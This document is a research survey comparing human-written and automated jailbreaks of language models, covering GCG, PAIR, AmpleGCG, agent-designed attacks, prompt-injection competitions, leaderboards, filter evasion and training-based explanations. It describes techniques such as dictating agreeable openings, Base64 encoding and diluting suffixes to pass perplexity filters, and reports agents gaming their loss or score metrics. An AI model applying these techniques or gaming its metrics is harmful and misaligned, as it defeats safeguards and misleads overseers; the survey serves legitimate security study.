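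In two cases, the search had little success until a person changed the template. On GPT-4o, the standard template scored 0%, and adding random search helped little. The table shows the template that the researchers rewrote for that model. On R2D2, which had been trained to resist GCG, the standard template with search and self-transfer reached 12%. The researchers reasoned that R2D2 had learned to refuse prompts made of a request followed by a suffix, so they wrote a prompt with a different layout that included an example for the model to imitate. This prompt scored 90% before any search. The search program could not have made this change because it altered only the suffix tokens.

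Writing the template also combined manual and automatic steps. The researchers proposed the rules themselves, tried them one at a time on GPT-3.5, and used the log-probability of the desired first word to see which ones helped.

### Language models that write the jailbreak

A language model can also write the jailbreak prompts in place of a person. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement). An attacker model writes a prompt, the target model replies, and a judge model decides whether the reply is a jailbreak. If it isn't, the attacker receives the prompt, the reply and the verdict, and writes an assessment of what to improve along with a new prompt. The target receives each prompt without any history. PAIR needs only the target's replies, and it produces ordinary readable text.

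With up to 90 queries for each of 100 requests, PAIR jailbroke Vicuna on 88% of the requests, Gemini Pro on 73%, GPT-3.5 on 51% and GPT-4 on 48%. It jailbroke Llama-2 on only 4% and Claude 2.1 on none.

This automatic method still relies on instructions written by people. Chao and colleagues wrote three sets for the attacker, based on role-play, logical argument and appeals to authority, each with example prompts. When they removed the examples, success on Vicuna fell from 93% to 76%. Removing the instruction to assess each attempt lowered it to 87%, but this smaller drop may be due to chance, since the unaltered system scored 93% in this test and 88% in the main one.

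With the role-play instructions alone, PAIR found 82 jailbreaks on Vicuna, almost as many as with all three sets together. Yu's team similarly found that some plain requests needed a device such as a fictional setting before automatic rewriting could help. In PAIR, the people who wrote the instructions supplied that device. Most successes came in the first or second round of a conversation, and further rounds helped less and less. PAIR therefore seems to work more by trying many openings based on human ideas than by learning from refusals.

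The judge affects both what PAIR finds and how researchers count it, because the search stops at the first reply the judge accepts. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard, an open classifier, partly for its low false positive rate. Compared with human labels on 100 examples, it wrongly accepted 7% of the failures and missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. At that rate, 90 attempts could produce many false successes. But the judge accepted none of about 9,000 replies from Claude 2.1, so it rarely classifies a plain refusal as a jailbreak. It is more likely to wrongly accept vague or partly cooperative replies, and a longer search has more chances to produce one.

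In *AmpleGCG*, Liao and Sun (2024) trained a language model to write suffixes instead of readable prompts. They ran GCG on 445 requests, saved the candidates it tried and used two automatic judges to discard those that failed. They kept the 318 requests with suffixes that worked on both Llama-2 and Vicuna, then trained a copy of Llama-2-7B to produce a working suffix for each request.

The resulting generator, AmpleGCG, wrote 200 suffixes for a new request in about four seconds. At least one suffix worked for 99 of 100 test requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, though on average only about 11 of the 200 (roughly 5.5%) did. The four seconds exclude the time spent running GCG on the original 445 requests to prepare the generator. GCG took 122 hours on the 100 test requests, and at that rate the 445 would take more than 500 hours on Llama-2 alone.

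Another version, trained on suffixes for Vicuna and Guanaco, had a 98% success rate on the newest GPT-3.5 with 400 suffixes per request, but only 12% on GPT-4. Liao and Sun then added a handwritten affirmative phrase to the end of each suffix. This raised the success rate on an older GPT-3.5 from 80% to 90%. On GPT-4 the rate fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of two requests out of 50.

### Why a lower loss is not a harmful answer

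Many of AmpleGCG's training examples were suffixes that ordinary GCG would have discarded, because GCG attacks with only the lowest-loss suffix it finds. When Liao and Sun tested every candidate suffix from GCG searches on 30 requests, the share of requests with a working suffix rose from 20% to 77% on Llama-2. Some increase was inevitable because they tried a huge number of suffixes per request instead of one. But each successful request had more than 12,000 working suffixes on average, so suffixes with a higher loss often work.

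They also found that some low-loss suffixes fail because of the first-token bottleneck that Liu and colleagues described, since low losses on the later tokens can hide a high one at the start. Suppose the target opening has ten tokens:

| Suffix | Probability of the first token | Probability of each later token | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 99% | 3.09 |
| B | 60% | 70% | 3.72 |

GCG would choose suffix A, but the model would then start with a word other than "Sure" 95% of the time, and that word would often begin a refusal. With suffix B, the model would start with "Sure" 60% of the time, and it could then answer the request even though it might not repeat the rest of the target exactly. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024), which describes a later version of the generator, calls a low loss "neither sufficient nor necessary" for a jailbreak.

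The difference matters even more when an AI agent designs the search algorithm, because the loss then determines which algorithms are kept as well as which suffixes. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents such as Claude Code a library of 33 published methods, a script that tested new ones under a fixed computing budget, and instructions to find a better method. The agent studied the existing methods, wrote a new algorithm, tested it and repeated the process, in one case 124 times.

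One of their comparisons measures how well an algorithm can force a model to produce a random string of tokens. Because the target is unrelated to any harmful request, the test measures general skill at optimisation and excludes tricks for getting past refusals. The researchers removed such tricks from the older methods before comparing them, and they note that a method that ranks poorly here isn't necessarily a weak attack.

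On the open model Qwen-2.5-7B, one of the best published methods had an average loss of 4.02 on targets not used in development. An ordinary tuning program reduced this to 2.45 by adjusting the method's settings. The best algorithm produced by an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had a loss of 0.26. These losses are averages per token and correspond to typical probabilities of about 2%, 9% and 77% for each target token. On Llama-2, however, the same algorithm did worse than ordinary GCG, with a loss of 4.49 compared with 4.15, and GCG with tuned settings reached 3.05.

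A low loss in this comparison means only that the model is likely to produce the chosen string, so Panfilov and colleagues tried the algorithms on two more realistic tasks, although neither required a harmful answer. In a prompt-injection test on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist such attacks, an attack succeeded if the model wrote "Hacked" instead of following the user's harmless instruction. The best agent-designed algorithms succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best of the tuned older methods.

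The other test targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model that checks content for harm. An attack succeeded if the model judged a request about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to be harmless. The best agent-designed algorithm succeeded on up to 80% of requests, compared with less than 50% for existing methods. To get a harmful answer from a chatbot that uses such a checker, an attacker would also need the chatbot to comply.

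(An earlier abstract by Panfilov and colleagues gave 40% for the agent's algorithm and at most 10% for existing methods. Since both figures rose, the revision probably reflects changes to the tests or the older methods as well as better work by the agents.)

An agent running GPT-5.5 gave the clearest evidence that a lower loss can mean a worse attack. Within eight attempts, it found that it could put the target string in the starting input, so the model only had to repeat it. This method had the lowest loss of any agent's algorithm, 0.04, but did worse on Meta-SecAlign than the tuned older methods. The researchers told the agent to stop using the shortcut and left it out of the main comparison. In another run, Claude started each search from the best suffix of the previous one, which cut the loss to 0.03 but didn't help on new targets.

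People therefore set the goal, supplied the raw material and ruled out some of the results. Panfilov and colleagues found that the agents mostly combined published ideas and produced no fundamentally new algorithm. Two agents, one based on Claude and the other on Kimi K2.6, independently arrived at the same combination of two existing methods. The agents might have found something different with another library.

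### Two kinds or several scales

| Method | Who proposes candidates? | Who scores them? | What access does the search need? | Can a person read the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording by Zou and colleagues | A program writes the suffix, then a person rewords the request | A loss, then the person | Weights of other models, then the target's replies | The request, but little of the suffix |
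| Template and search by Andriushchenko and colleagues | People write the template, a program finds the suffix | Log-probabilities, then GPT-4 | Log-probabilities | The template, but not usually the suffix |
| PAIR | A language model with human instructions and examples | Another language model | Replies alone | Yes |
| AmpleGCG | A language model trained on GCG's suffixes | Automatic judges | Weights of source models for training, then the target's replies | Mostly no |
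| Claudini | An algorithm that an AI agent built from published methods | A loss that people chose | Weights | Sometimes in part |

The five methods here show that manual and automatic jailbreaks are not two distinct kinds. Whether a person wrote the prompt predicts how it reads and what access to the model the attack needs for DAN and GCG, but not for these five. No person writes PAIR's individual prompts, yet they read like human work, and the method needs only an ordinary user's access. Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote their template by hand but needed log-probabilities to refine it.

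Some attackers have a level of access between black-box and white-box. Claude's interface didn't provide log-probabilities, but it let developers write the first words of the model's reply. Andriushchenko and colleagues used this feature to supply the affirmative opening themselves, which made search unnecessary. They reported success on all 50 requests for every Claude model they tested, up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, Claude 2.1 took up to 100 tries per request, and GPT-4, which judged the responses, wrongly marked many of that model's responses as successful jailbreaks.

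Readability also comes in degrees, and it isn't a reliable way to tell whether a person or a program wrote the text. In the Claudini experiments, many suffixes for Meta-SecAlign contained fragments that resembled human instructions, while those for GPT-OSS-Safeguard were largely unreadable. Programs wrote both sets, so the difference was probably due partly to the target model.

A filter for improbable text does not separate human-written attacks from machine-generated ones. In tests by Chao and colleagues, such a filter cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 56% to 3%, but PAIR's only from 88% to 81%. On GPT-3.5, it cut PAIR's success rate from 51% to 17%. Liao and Sun got AmpleGCG's gibberish past a filter in 80% of cases by making the readable part of the message longer.

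These methods differ in how much people contribute to proposing candidates and in how general their choices are. Zou's colleague chose the words for each request, while Andriushchenko's team chose words that could be reused for every request to a given model. In PAIR, people chose general strategies and left the wording to a model. In Claudini, researchers left even the search method to an agent but decided what counted as progress. The machine does more at each step, but human choices still limit what it can find.

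The methods do seem to differ in kind on whether each new request needs fresh work from a person. Of the five methods, only the 30-second rewording does. This distinction is useful for estimating how much an attack would cost at scale, but it doesn't match the usual meaning of "manual". DAN is the standard example of a manual jailbreak, but once someone had written it, anyone could paste a new request into it.

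A method can be mostly manual in some respects and mostly automatic in others, so "manual" and "automatic" are better understood as the ends of several scales. FAR.AI, for example, uses both random searches and searches guided by experts. When a method combines manual and automatic work, a single success rate can't show whether the person or the program was responsible for the success. Finding out requires running the method without one of their contributions, as Chao and colleagues did when they removed the examples from PAIR.

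## Whether automatic search outperforms people

When Zou and colleagues published GCG in 2023, they argued that automatic attacks were faster and more effective than human engineering. Experience with images gave them reason to expect this. In most of computer security, people find the new attacks and use software to help, but an algorithm using little compute could fool an image classifier far more reliably than any person could. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that researchers then approached language models as if they were the same kind of problem, with disappointing results. They write that existing automatic attacks on language models are slow and compute-intensive, and that expert humans routinely outperform them. Nasr and Carlini had both worked on GCG, so they were partly criticizing their own method.

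### What a fair comparison needs

To test either claim, researchers would have to give people and programs the same target models, requests, access, budget and judge. The budget is the hardest to equalise. A person may think for ten minutes between prompts, while a program can send thousands overnight, so a limit on the number of prompts favours people and a limit on hours favours programs. Access is a problem because GCG needs a model's weights, which would be of little use to someone writing prompts by hand. The judge matters because Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that its errors favour nonsense suffixes.

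Early comparisons did not meet these conditions. A 2024 study by Li and others, cited in *Guarding the Guardrails*, found that defences tested by their developers only on single prompts were weak against people who attacked over several turns of conversation. The study exposed a gap in the tests, but the people had both human judgement and extra turns, which the earlier attacks lacked. Measuring the effect of each separately would require a program that could also hold a conversation.

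### A competition between people and a program

Nasr and colleagues made the most direct comparison of people and automatic search, though they used prompt injections instead of jailbreaks. An AI agent worked through office and travel tasks in a simulated environment called AgentDojo. The attacker planted text in the output of the agent's tools to try to make the agent do something its user had not requested.

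The human competitors and the program both attacked 29 scenarios, each of which paired a model with a defence. The humans took part in an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The program ran an evolutionary search of up to 800 queries, in which one language model rewrote earlier attempts and another scored the results from 1 to 10. The search then built on a selection of past attempts that included the best ones.

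| Attacker | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best participant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Search program, one run per scenario | 69% |
| Two other participants who tried all 29 | Below 69% |

A scenario counts toward the 100% figure if any participant broke it, so the comparison is between a crowd and a single run of a program. This gives the crowd a large statistical advantage. If 100 people each have an independent 3% chance of breaking a scenario, there is a 95% chance that at least one will. The best individual beat the program by only about two scenarios out of 29, and the program beat the other two people who attempted the full set.

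Nasr and colleagues also note that the program's results varied a lot from run to run, and they expect that repeated runs would help significantly. If every scenario had a 69% chance of being broken in each run, two runs would break about 90% of them. The gain would be smaller if the failures came mostly from a few scenarios that the program could hardly ever break.

People seemed to need fewer queries. One participant used as few as 50, while the program was allowed up to 800. But that limit is much higher than the number of queries the program needed for a typical success. It usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, and when it succeeded, the median number of queries to its first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and the defence.

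The human attackers would have looked weak if judged by success rate per submission, even though they beat every challenge in the competition. Only 0.2% to 0.3% of their submissions worked against GPT-5 Mini when it was protected by Prompt Sandwiching, a defence that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Many submissions came from inexperienced people or spammers. Some failures were also attempts to shorten an attack that already worked, because shorter prompts earned more points and the shortest one for each challenge won $200.

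The human and automated attackers also had different information, and neither had better access in every respect. Participants did not know which model they were attacking or whether a defence was in place, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions. The program received the agent's output as text and, when the defence was a detector, the detector's confidence score.

Nasr and colleagues tested jailbreak defences only with automatic attacks. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prompts, rewarding it when a prompt came closer to producing a harmful answer. This attack succeeded on 100% of requests against Circuit Breakers, a defence that trains the target model on attacks, and on 98% against RPO, which adds a protective prompt. GCG reached 96% against RPO. People could hardly have improved on these rates, so for these targets the remaining differences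 would be in time and cost.

The jailbreak results also depended on substantial human work. The researchers designed a scoring function for each defence and gave the attacking model the methods section of the paper describing that defence. They checked successes by hand because the attacking model sometimes found ways to raise its score without a real attack. Against one defence, the goal was to make the target model repeat a phrase, and the attacking model learned to write the phrase many times, because language models tend to echo repetition.

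### Ready-made triggers in a classroom

In the red-teaming challenge in *Guarding the Guardrails*, 48 master's students in Rome had two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. They produced 1,364 conversations, of which 185 succeeded. The students had no time or equipment to run an automatic search, but they could paste in triggers that earlier studies had found automatically.

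These triggers worked in 12 of 51 conversations, or 23.5%. The best of the seven families of handwritten techniques succeeded 17.2% of the time, and plain requests with no technique succeeded 6.4% of the time. But with only 51 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the triggers runs from about 14% to 37%, which includes the rate for the best handwritten family. Versions of DAN succeeded more often than the triggers, in 7 of 22 conversations, or 31.8%, although that sample is even smaller.

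Nobody assigned the techniques at random, so differences between tasks could also have affected the ranking. In one of the students' nine tasks, breaking an arbitrary rule in the system prompt, 48% of attempts succeeded, so a technique that students used often on that task would look stronger than it was. The triggers had another advantage, because the earlier studies had already discarded many strings that failed. The 23.5% success rate is for reusing strings that a search had already found, and it doesn't account for the effort of finding them.

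### Random and expert attacks on commercial models

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) tested newer and better-defended systems. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, a few of their own and the rest from published research, code repositories and online communities. Some blocks place the harmful request inside a fictional or technical document. Others add a persona, encode the text or send a fixed follow-up message. The blocks can form more than 100 million combinations.

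A program drew 1,000 of these combinations at random. One experienced red-teamer then built another 500 from the same blocks, using knowledge of what tends to work. The researchers tested all 1,500 on each model in three stages, so that weak attacks dropped out early. An attack had to succeed on at least half of 8 requests in a domain such as chemistry or cybersecurity to pass the first stage, and on at least half of another 24 to pass the second. It counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in the final stage.

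| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The expert's attacks were about 12 times as likely as the random ones to be universal on Grok and about 26 times as likely on Gemini. They were also more likely to work in three or more domains. This is strong evidence that the expert's experience helped, but random draws represent automatic search poorly. A program such as GCG uses each result to choose the next candidate, while the program here drew its combinations without regard to what had worked.

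A program that analysed its first thousand attempts could have discovered some of the expert's preferences and probably closed much of the gap. Timm and colleagues used the random attacks to measure how much each block raised the success rate. Five blocks that appeared far more often in the expert's attacks than in the random ones all raised it, while five that the expert left out had a negligible effect or lowered it.

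The expert also exposed the same kind of weakness as the random attacks. Across the ten combinations of domain with the two vulnerable models, the success rates of random and expert attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93, so the two nearly always did well in the same domains. This may be partly because the expert had to use the same blocks as the program and spread the attacks evenly across 23 core strategies. Someone free to invent a new approach might have found other weaknesses. The study also had only one red-teamer, so it can't show how much experts differ.

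The counts are probably too low because the automatic judge was strict. Compared with human labels, it wrongly accepted 2.3% of failed attacks and missed 23.6% of successful ones. If those errors were spread evenly, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the 75% threshold. In biology the judge missed a third of the successes, so even an attack that always worked would score only about 67%, too low to count as universal. But ten biological jailbreaks on an older model, Grok 4.3, did pass the threshold, which suggests the errors were concentrated on certain attacks. Timm and colleagues think the errors were similar enough across models to leave the ranking unchanged.

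### What a failed search can establish

The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are somewhat informative because the same toolkit found hundreds of universal jailbreaks on the other two models, so it could succeed when a model was vulnerable to these attacks. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues checked their search methods in a similar way, using problems they knew had solutions, and the methods failed on most of them.

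But even within FAR.AI's own set of attacks, there could be many jailbreaks that the test missed. When 1,000 random draws produce no successes, a standard rule puts the 95% upper limit on the true success rate at about 3 in 1,000. Out of 100 million combinations, that is up to 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The true number could be zero, and the expert's failure makes a high number less likely, but the test can't distinguish zero from a few thousand.

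The set also excludes some of the strongest attacks, because Timm and colleagues left out every method that adjusts its prompts in response to the target, including GCG. Running such a search on every model and request would have cost too much. They tested the models only through chat, not as agents that use tools over many steps. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the project, warns that the result is "not a certificate of safety".

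Testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks in two models in which FAR.AI found none. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI's expert red-teamers found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5, the older of the two, that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. It also worked when the model was acting as an agent over several turns.

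The other model was GPT-5.6. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security company's account of OpenAI's system card for the model, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch. Some took only hours to develop. They supported long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and writing software to exploit them, and they did not appear to reduce the model's scores on public tests of hacking skill.

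OpenAI had searched heavily for such jailbreaks itself. According to the system card, its automatic search used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, of computing on one Nvidia A100 chip. OpenAI also used expert testers from inside and outside the company.

The evidence doesn't show that a few people did in hours what automatic search had failed to do in 80 chip-years. OpenAI's search may have found other jailbreaks that the company fixed before AISI started, in which case AISI was attacking a model whose easier weaknesses had already been removed. AISI may also have found its jailbreaks partly by automatic means. Davies, who leads this kind of testing at the institute, has said that his team uses a range of techniques.

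AISI's results don't contradict FAR.AI's either. According to Penligent, OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks AISI had reported, and FAR.AI tested the released model. Davies also calls a jailbreak universal only if it lets a user carry out a harmful process that takes many interactions with the model, while FAR.AI counts the share of separate requests the model answers. A model might answer 80% of separate questions and still stop an attacker at one essential step, or help with a long hacking task while refusing most questions about chemistry.

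Failed attacks do not prove that a model has no weaknesses. Nasr and colleagues write that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". The original papers on most of the 12 defences they examined reported attack success rates near zero. Stronger attacks, designed for each defence, raised the rate above 90% for most of them. Safeguards against chemical and biological misuse also weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's report on Gray Swan's tracker of AI risks.

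### The cost of an attack

FAR.AI's dollar figures cover only the random search, which makes the full cost of an attack hard to compare. They apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and they exclude the cost of the red-teamer's time and experience. An expert whose attacks work 77% of the time may need only one or two tries on Grok. Someone without that experience would have to hire an expert, gain the experience or pay for the random search, which at $58 is probably the cheapest option.

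The competition run by Nasr and colleagues had 40 challenges, with an average of $500 in prizes per challenge. That figure excludes the unpaid hours of everyone who won nothing. The cost of the automatic attacks is also hard to state. GCG tests hundreds of thousands of suffixes, but it can do so on the attacker's own copy of an open model. A program that attacks a commercial model directly needs far fewer queries, but the attacker has to pay for each one, and the provider may close the account.

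Whether a program is cheaper than a person also depends on how many requests the attacker has. A universal jailbreak that cost $278 to find would cost less than 30 cents per request if someone used it 1,000 times. A person who spends an hour persuading a model to answer one question has to spend another hour on the next, unless they can reuse the approach. DAN was handwritten, but anyone could reuse it with little effort. The cost of repeated use depends on whether the attack is universal, and both people and programs can find universal attacks.

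The claim that automatic attacks are faster therefore holds best for many requests to a model that the program can query freely. For one request to a well-defended commercial model, an expert may well be faster. None of the studies here tested this directly by comparing the hours that people and programs spent on the same jailbreaks.

### Which attacks are easier to detect

A jailbreak that works on a model may still fail against a filter in front of it. The filter that researchers most often use against suffixes relies on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens, it is

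PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁))

If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity would be 10. Gibberish scores much higher because the model gives most of its tokens a low probability. The filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a chosen limit. A low limit catches more attacks but also blocks more ordinary messages with typos, code or unusual names.

Because perplexity is an average, an attacker can dilute a suffix with readable text. Suppose each token in normal text has a probability of 1 in 10, and each token in a 20-token suffix has a probability of 1 in 10,000. If the suffix follows a 20-token request in normal text, the whole prompt has a perplexity of 316. If it follows 180 tokens of normal text, the perplexity falls to 20, close to the 10 of normal text alone. Liao and Sun used this method to get AmpleGCG's suffixes past a filter. A defender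 can respond by checking short stretches of the prompt separately, but each extra check makes it more likely that a harmless prompt will be blocked.

In 2023 the filter gave people an advantage because they usually wrote their prompts in normal sentences. Programs have since caught up. PAIR's prompts were readable from the start, and so were those written by the model that Nasr and colleagues trained. One of these prompts asked for material for a spy thriller, as a person might.

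Trained detectors, which look for signs of an attack instead of improbable wording, have not restored the difference between automatic and human attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested four of them against prompt injection. Their search program succeeded more than 90% of the time against three and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. Human participants also got past the detectors. Many successful attacks resembled routine office notes, such as a reminder that company policy requires an extra step. A detector strict enough to block these would also block real notes. The existing detectors already interfered with ordinary work. An agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its ordinary tasks without a defence but only 39% with PIGuard.

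Another approach is to check what the model is about to produce. An attacker can disguise a request for weapon instructions in many ways, but a useful answer has to contain the dangerous information in some form. Timm and colleagues recommend combining several safeguards, including filters on prompts and replies, monitors that check a model's reasoning, and classifiers that examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. An answer in code might get past a filter that checks only the reply, but a classifier may still detect its subject from the activations.

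One of these defences is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the first version of which the company deployed with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, after testers had spent thousands of hours attacking it. While working with Anthropic on the classifiers, Davies's team found a number of attacks, which the two organisations then worked to fix. Timm and colleagues cite a 2026 successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, to support their advice to monitor activations. They attribute the strength of the best models to more than a year of this kind of testing and repair. Human attackers have therefore contributed to the defences that now defeat FAR.AI's random attacks.

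A provider can also detect an attacker by the number of attempts. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that security staff may notice someone who keeps trying after refusals. A program that sends hundreds of prompts to a commercial model is more likely to be noticed than a person who sends 20. A program can avoid this risk by searching on an open model and sending only the finished suffix, as long as the suffix also works on the commercial model.

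### Rating the harm as well as the success

Even a fair comparison of success rates would not measure how much the attacker gained. FAR.AI's judge checked whether an answer was specific and relevant, but not whether it was accurate. Earlier research found that jailbreaks can make a model less capable, an effect called the "jailbreak tax". A newer study cited by Timm and colleagues suggests that the effect disappears as models improve. Where it persists, an attack with a high success rate could be less useful to an attacker than one that rarely works but leaves the model's abilities intact.

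In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published a draft system for rating jailbreaks. According to Kumari in *Explained*, the system is meant to measure the severity of attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards. It scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four measures, which Tom's Hardware describes as follows.

| Measure | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
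|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing models and tools | Close to what the model could do without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, with no redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A skilled person must steer it | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

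Capability gain and scope describe how severe a jailbreak is, while deployment and discovery describe how likely someone is to use it. The scores add up to a rating from low to critical, but capability gain sets a floor and a ceiling for that rating. A jailbreak that always gets a model to help flood a website with traffic would have an attack success rate of 100%, but its capability gain could be zero because criminals already sell that service. A jailbreak that works one time in 20 could rate much higher if it let the attacker find unknown flaws in important software.

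Anthropic had published an early draft of a similar system when it restored access to Claude Fable 5. That draft also adds four scores, and its highest band is called CJS-4, according to SecurityBrief UK. Both systems compare a jailbreak with the tools available at the time, so the same jailbreak may be rated lower two years later if other models have caught up. The ratings are therefore more useful for deciding what to fix first than for tracking whether models are becoming more secure. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on its draft before then.

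Ease of deployment and ease of discovery also matter when comparing people with programs. A long conversation that only an expert can steer would score low on ease of deployment. A suffix that took a lot of computation to find would score low on ease of discovery, although anyone could use it afterwards. If its finder posted it online, its discovery score could rise from 0 to 3 overnight, while its success rate would stay the same until the developer blocked it.

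## Explanations from how models are trained

Success rates and severity scores measure only what a jailbreak achieves. To explain why a model refuses a request in one form and answers it in another, some researchers look at how the model was trained. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), an early account that others were still testing in 2026, proposed two ways in which safety training fails.

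### Two hypotheses

Competing objectives is the hypothesis that refusing can conflict with other things training has taught the model to do. It rests on three premises:

1. Training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly, for following instructions and for refusing harmful requests.
2. Some prompts set these aims against each other, because a refusal would be an unlikely continuation or would disobey an instruction that looks harmless.
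3. Safety training does not make refusal win every such conflict.

If all three are true, some prompts will make the model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. In the simplest example, the user tells the model to begin its reply with a cheerful agreement. Training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions, so the model follows this one. Refusals rarely follow a cheerful agreement in pretraining text, so the most likely continuation is an answer. Wei and colleagues explain DAN in much the same way, since its prompt contains dense instructions for playing a character and for how the model's replies should begin.

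Mismatched generalization is the hypothesis that a model's abilities reach inputs that its safety training did not cover. Its premises are:

1. Pretraining uses a larger and more varied body of text than safety training does.
2. A model can therefore understand and answer requests in forms that its safety training never included.
3. Its refusals do not extend to all of those forms.

The main example is Base64, a standard code that turns text into letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 could decode requests written in Base64, probably because its pretraining data included the code, but its safety training probably didn't include such unnatural text.

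The first two premises of each argument are hard to dispute, but the third needs evidence because training can generalise well beyond its examples. For instance, developers had claimed that safety training in one language carries over to others.

### The evidence from GPT-4 and Claude

Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods, including the plain request on its own, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming, so the companies had already tried to prevent these cases. They labelled each reply by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear, without grading its accuracy. The table shows the share of requests that got an on-topic answer.

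| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Dictates an agreeable opening | 22% | 0% |
| Dictates "Hello!" as the opening | 6% | 0% |
| Forbids wording typical of refusals | 25% | 16% |
| Encourages wording typical of refusals | 0% | 0% |
| Request and reply both in Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| Only the request in Base64 | 9% | 0% |
| Only the reply in Base64 | 6% | 3% |
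| Combination of several methods | 94% | 81% |

The competing-objectives explanation predicts that "Hello!" will work less well than an agreeable opening, because a refusal can easily follow a greeting. The GPT-4 results fit this prediction, but the agreeable opening worked on only seven requests and "Hello!" on two. Even if those two were among the seven, an exact paired test would give p = 0.06. The rules about wording are stronger evidence, since they worked on eight requests and the reversed rules on none (p = 0.008 by the same test). However, the reversed rules encouraged the model to apologise, so they may have made refusals more likely as well as removing the pressure against them.

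The Base64 results fit mismatched generalization less well than the example suggests. When only the request was in Base64, GPT-4 still refused 88% of the time, so its refusals mostly extended to Base64. The attack also needed an encoded reply, which changes how a refusal would have to begin. Wei and colleagues compare this with dictating the opening of the reply, their example of competing objectives. They conclude that encoding the request matters more than encoding the reply, but the evidence is thin. Encoding only the request worked for three requests on GPT-4 and none on Claude, while encoding only the reply worked for two on GPT-4 and one on Claude.

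Combined attacks were by far the strongest. The combination in the table also worked on 93% of 317 new requests to GPT-4 and 87% of the same requests to Claude, although both models refused all 317 when they were asked without an attack. This is good evidence that the hypotheses help people design attacks, but it doesn't show which hypothesis is right, because the combination drew on both. Wei and colleagues say that without access to the models' internals they could offer only "indirect confirmation".

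The comparison with GPT-3.5 is better evidence for mismatched generalization. GPT-3.5 could not follow requests in Base64, and 91% of its replies were unclear. GPT-4 could follow them and answered a third. The vulnerability appeared along with the ability, as the hypothesis predicts. Claude's behaviour with role-play also fits. It refused every role-play attack, and it still refused when the request inside the role-play was harmless. This suggests that its training taught it to react to the form of the prompt, which would leave other forms uncovered.

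Wei and colleagues argued from these results that larger models would not solve the problem. A larger model gains abilities that safety training must then cover. The conflict between objectives also remains, because the usual reinforcement learning method penalises a model for drifting too far from its pretrained version, which trades safety against fluency even during safety training.

### Telling the hypotheses apart

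Either hypothesis can explain an attack that has already worked. Researchers can always say afterward that something outweighed the refusal, or that safety training didn't cover the prompt well enough. Used this way, neither hypothesis can be shown to be wrong. To test them, researchers need to measure the conflict or the coverage before they run the attack.

To test the competing objectives explanation, researchers could measure the probability that the pretrained model assigns to a refusal after each prompt. If prompts that make a refusal improbable worked no better than prompts that don't, that would be evidence against the part of the hypothesis about fluent text. To test mismatched generalization, researchers would need a record of what safety training contained. If attacks worked as often with forms of input that the training covered thoroughly as with forms it left out, poor coverage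 could not be the cause.

The hypotheses also predict that different repairs will work. If a developer adds many refusals of Base64 requests to the safety training, mismatched generalization predicts that new harmful requests in Base64 will fail, while prompts that dictate the opening of the reply should work about as well as before. If the developer instead gives safety more weight relative to instruction-following, the competing objectives hypothesis predicts that those prompts will work less well, even without new kinds of training examples.

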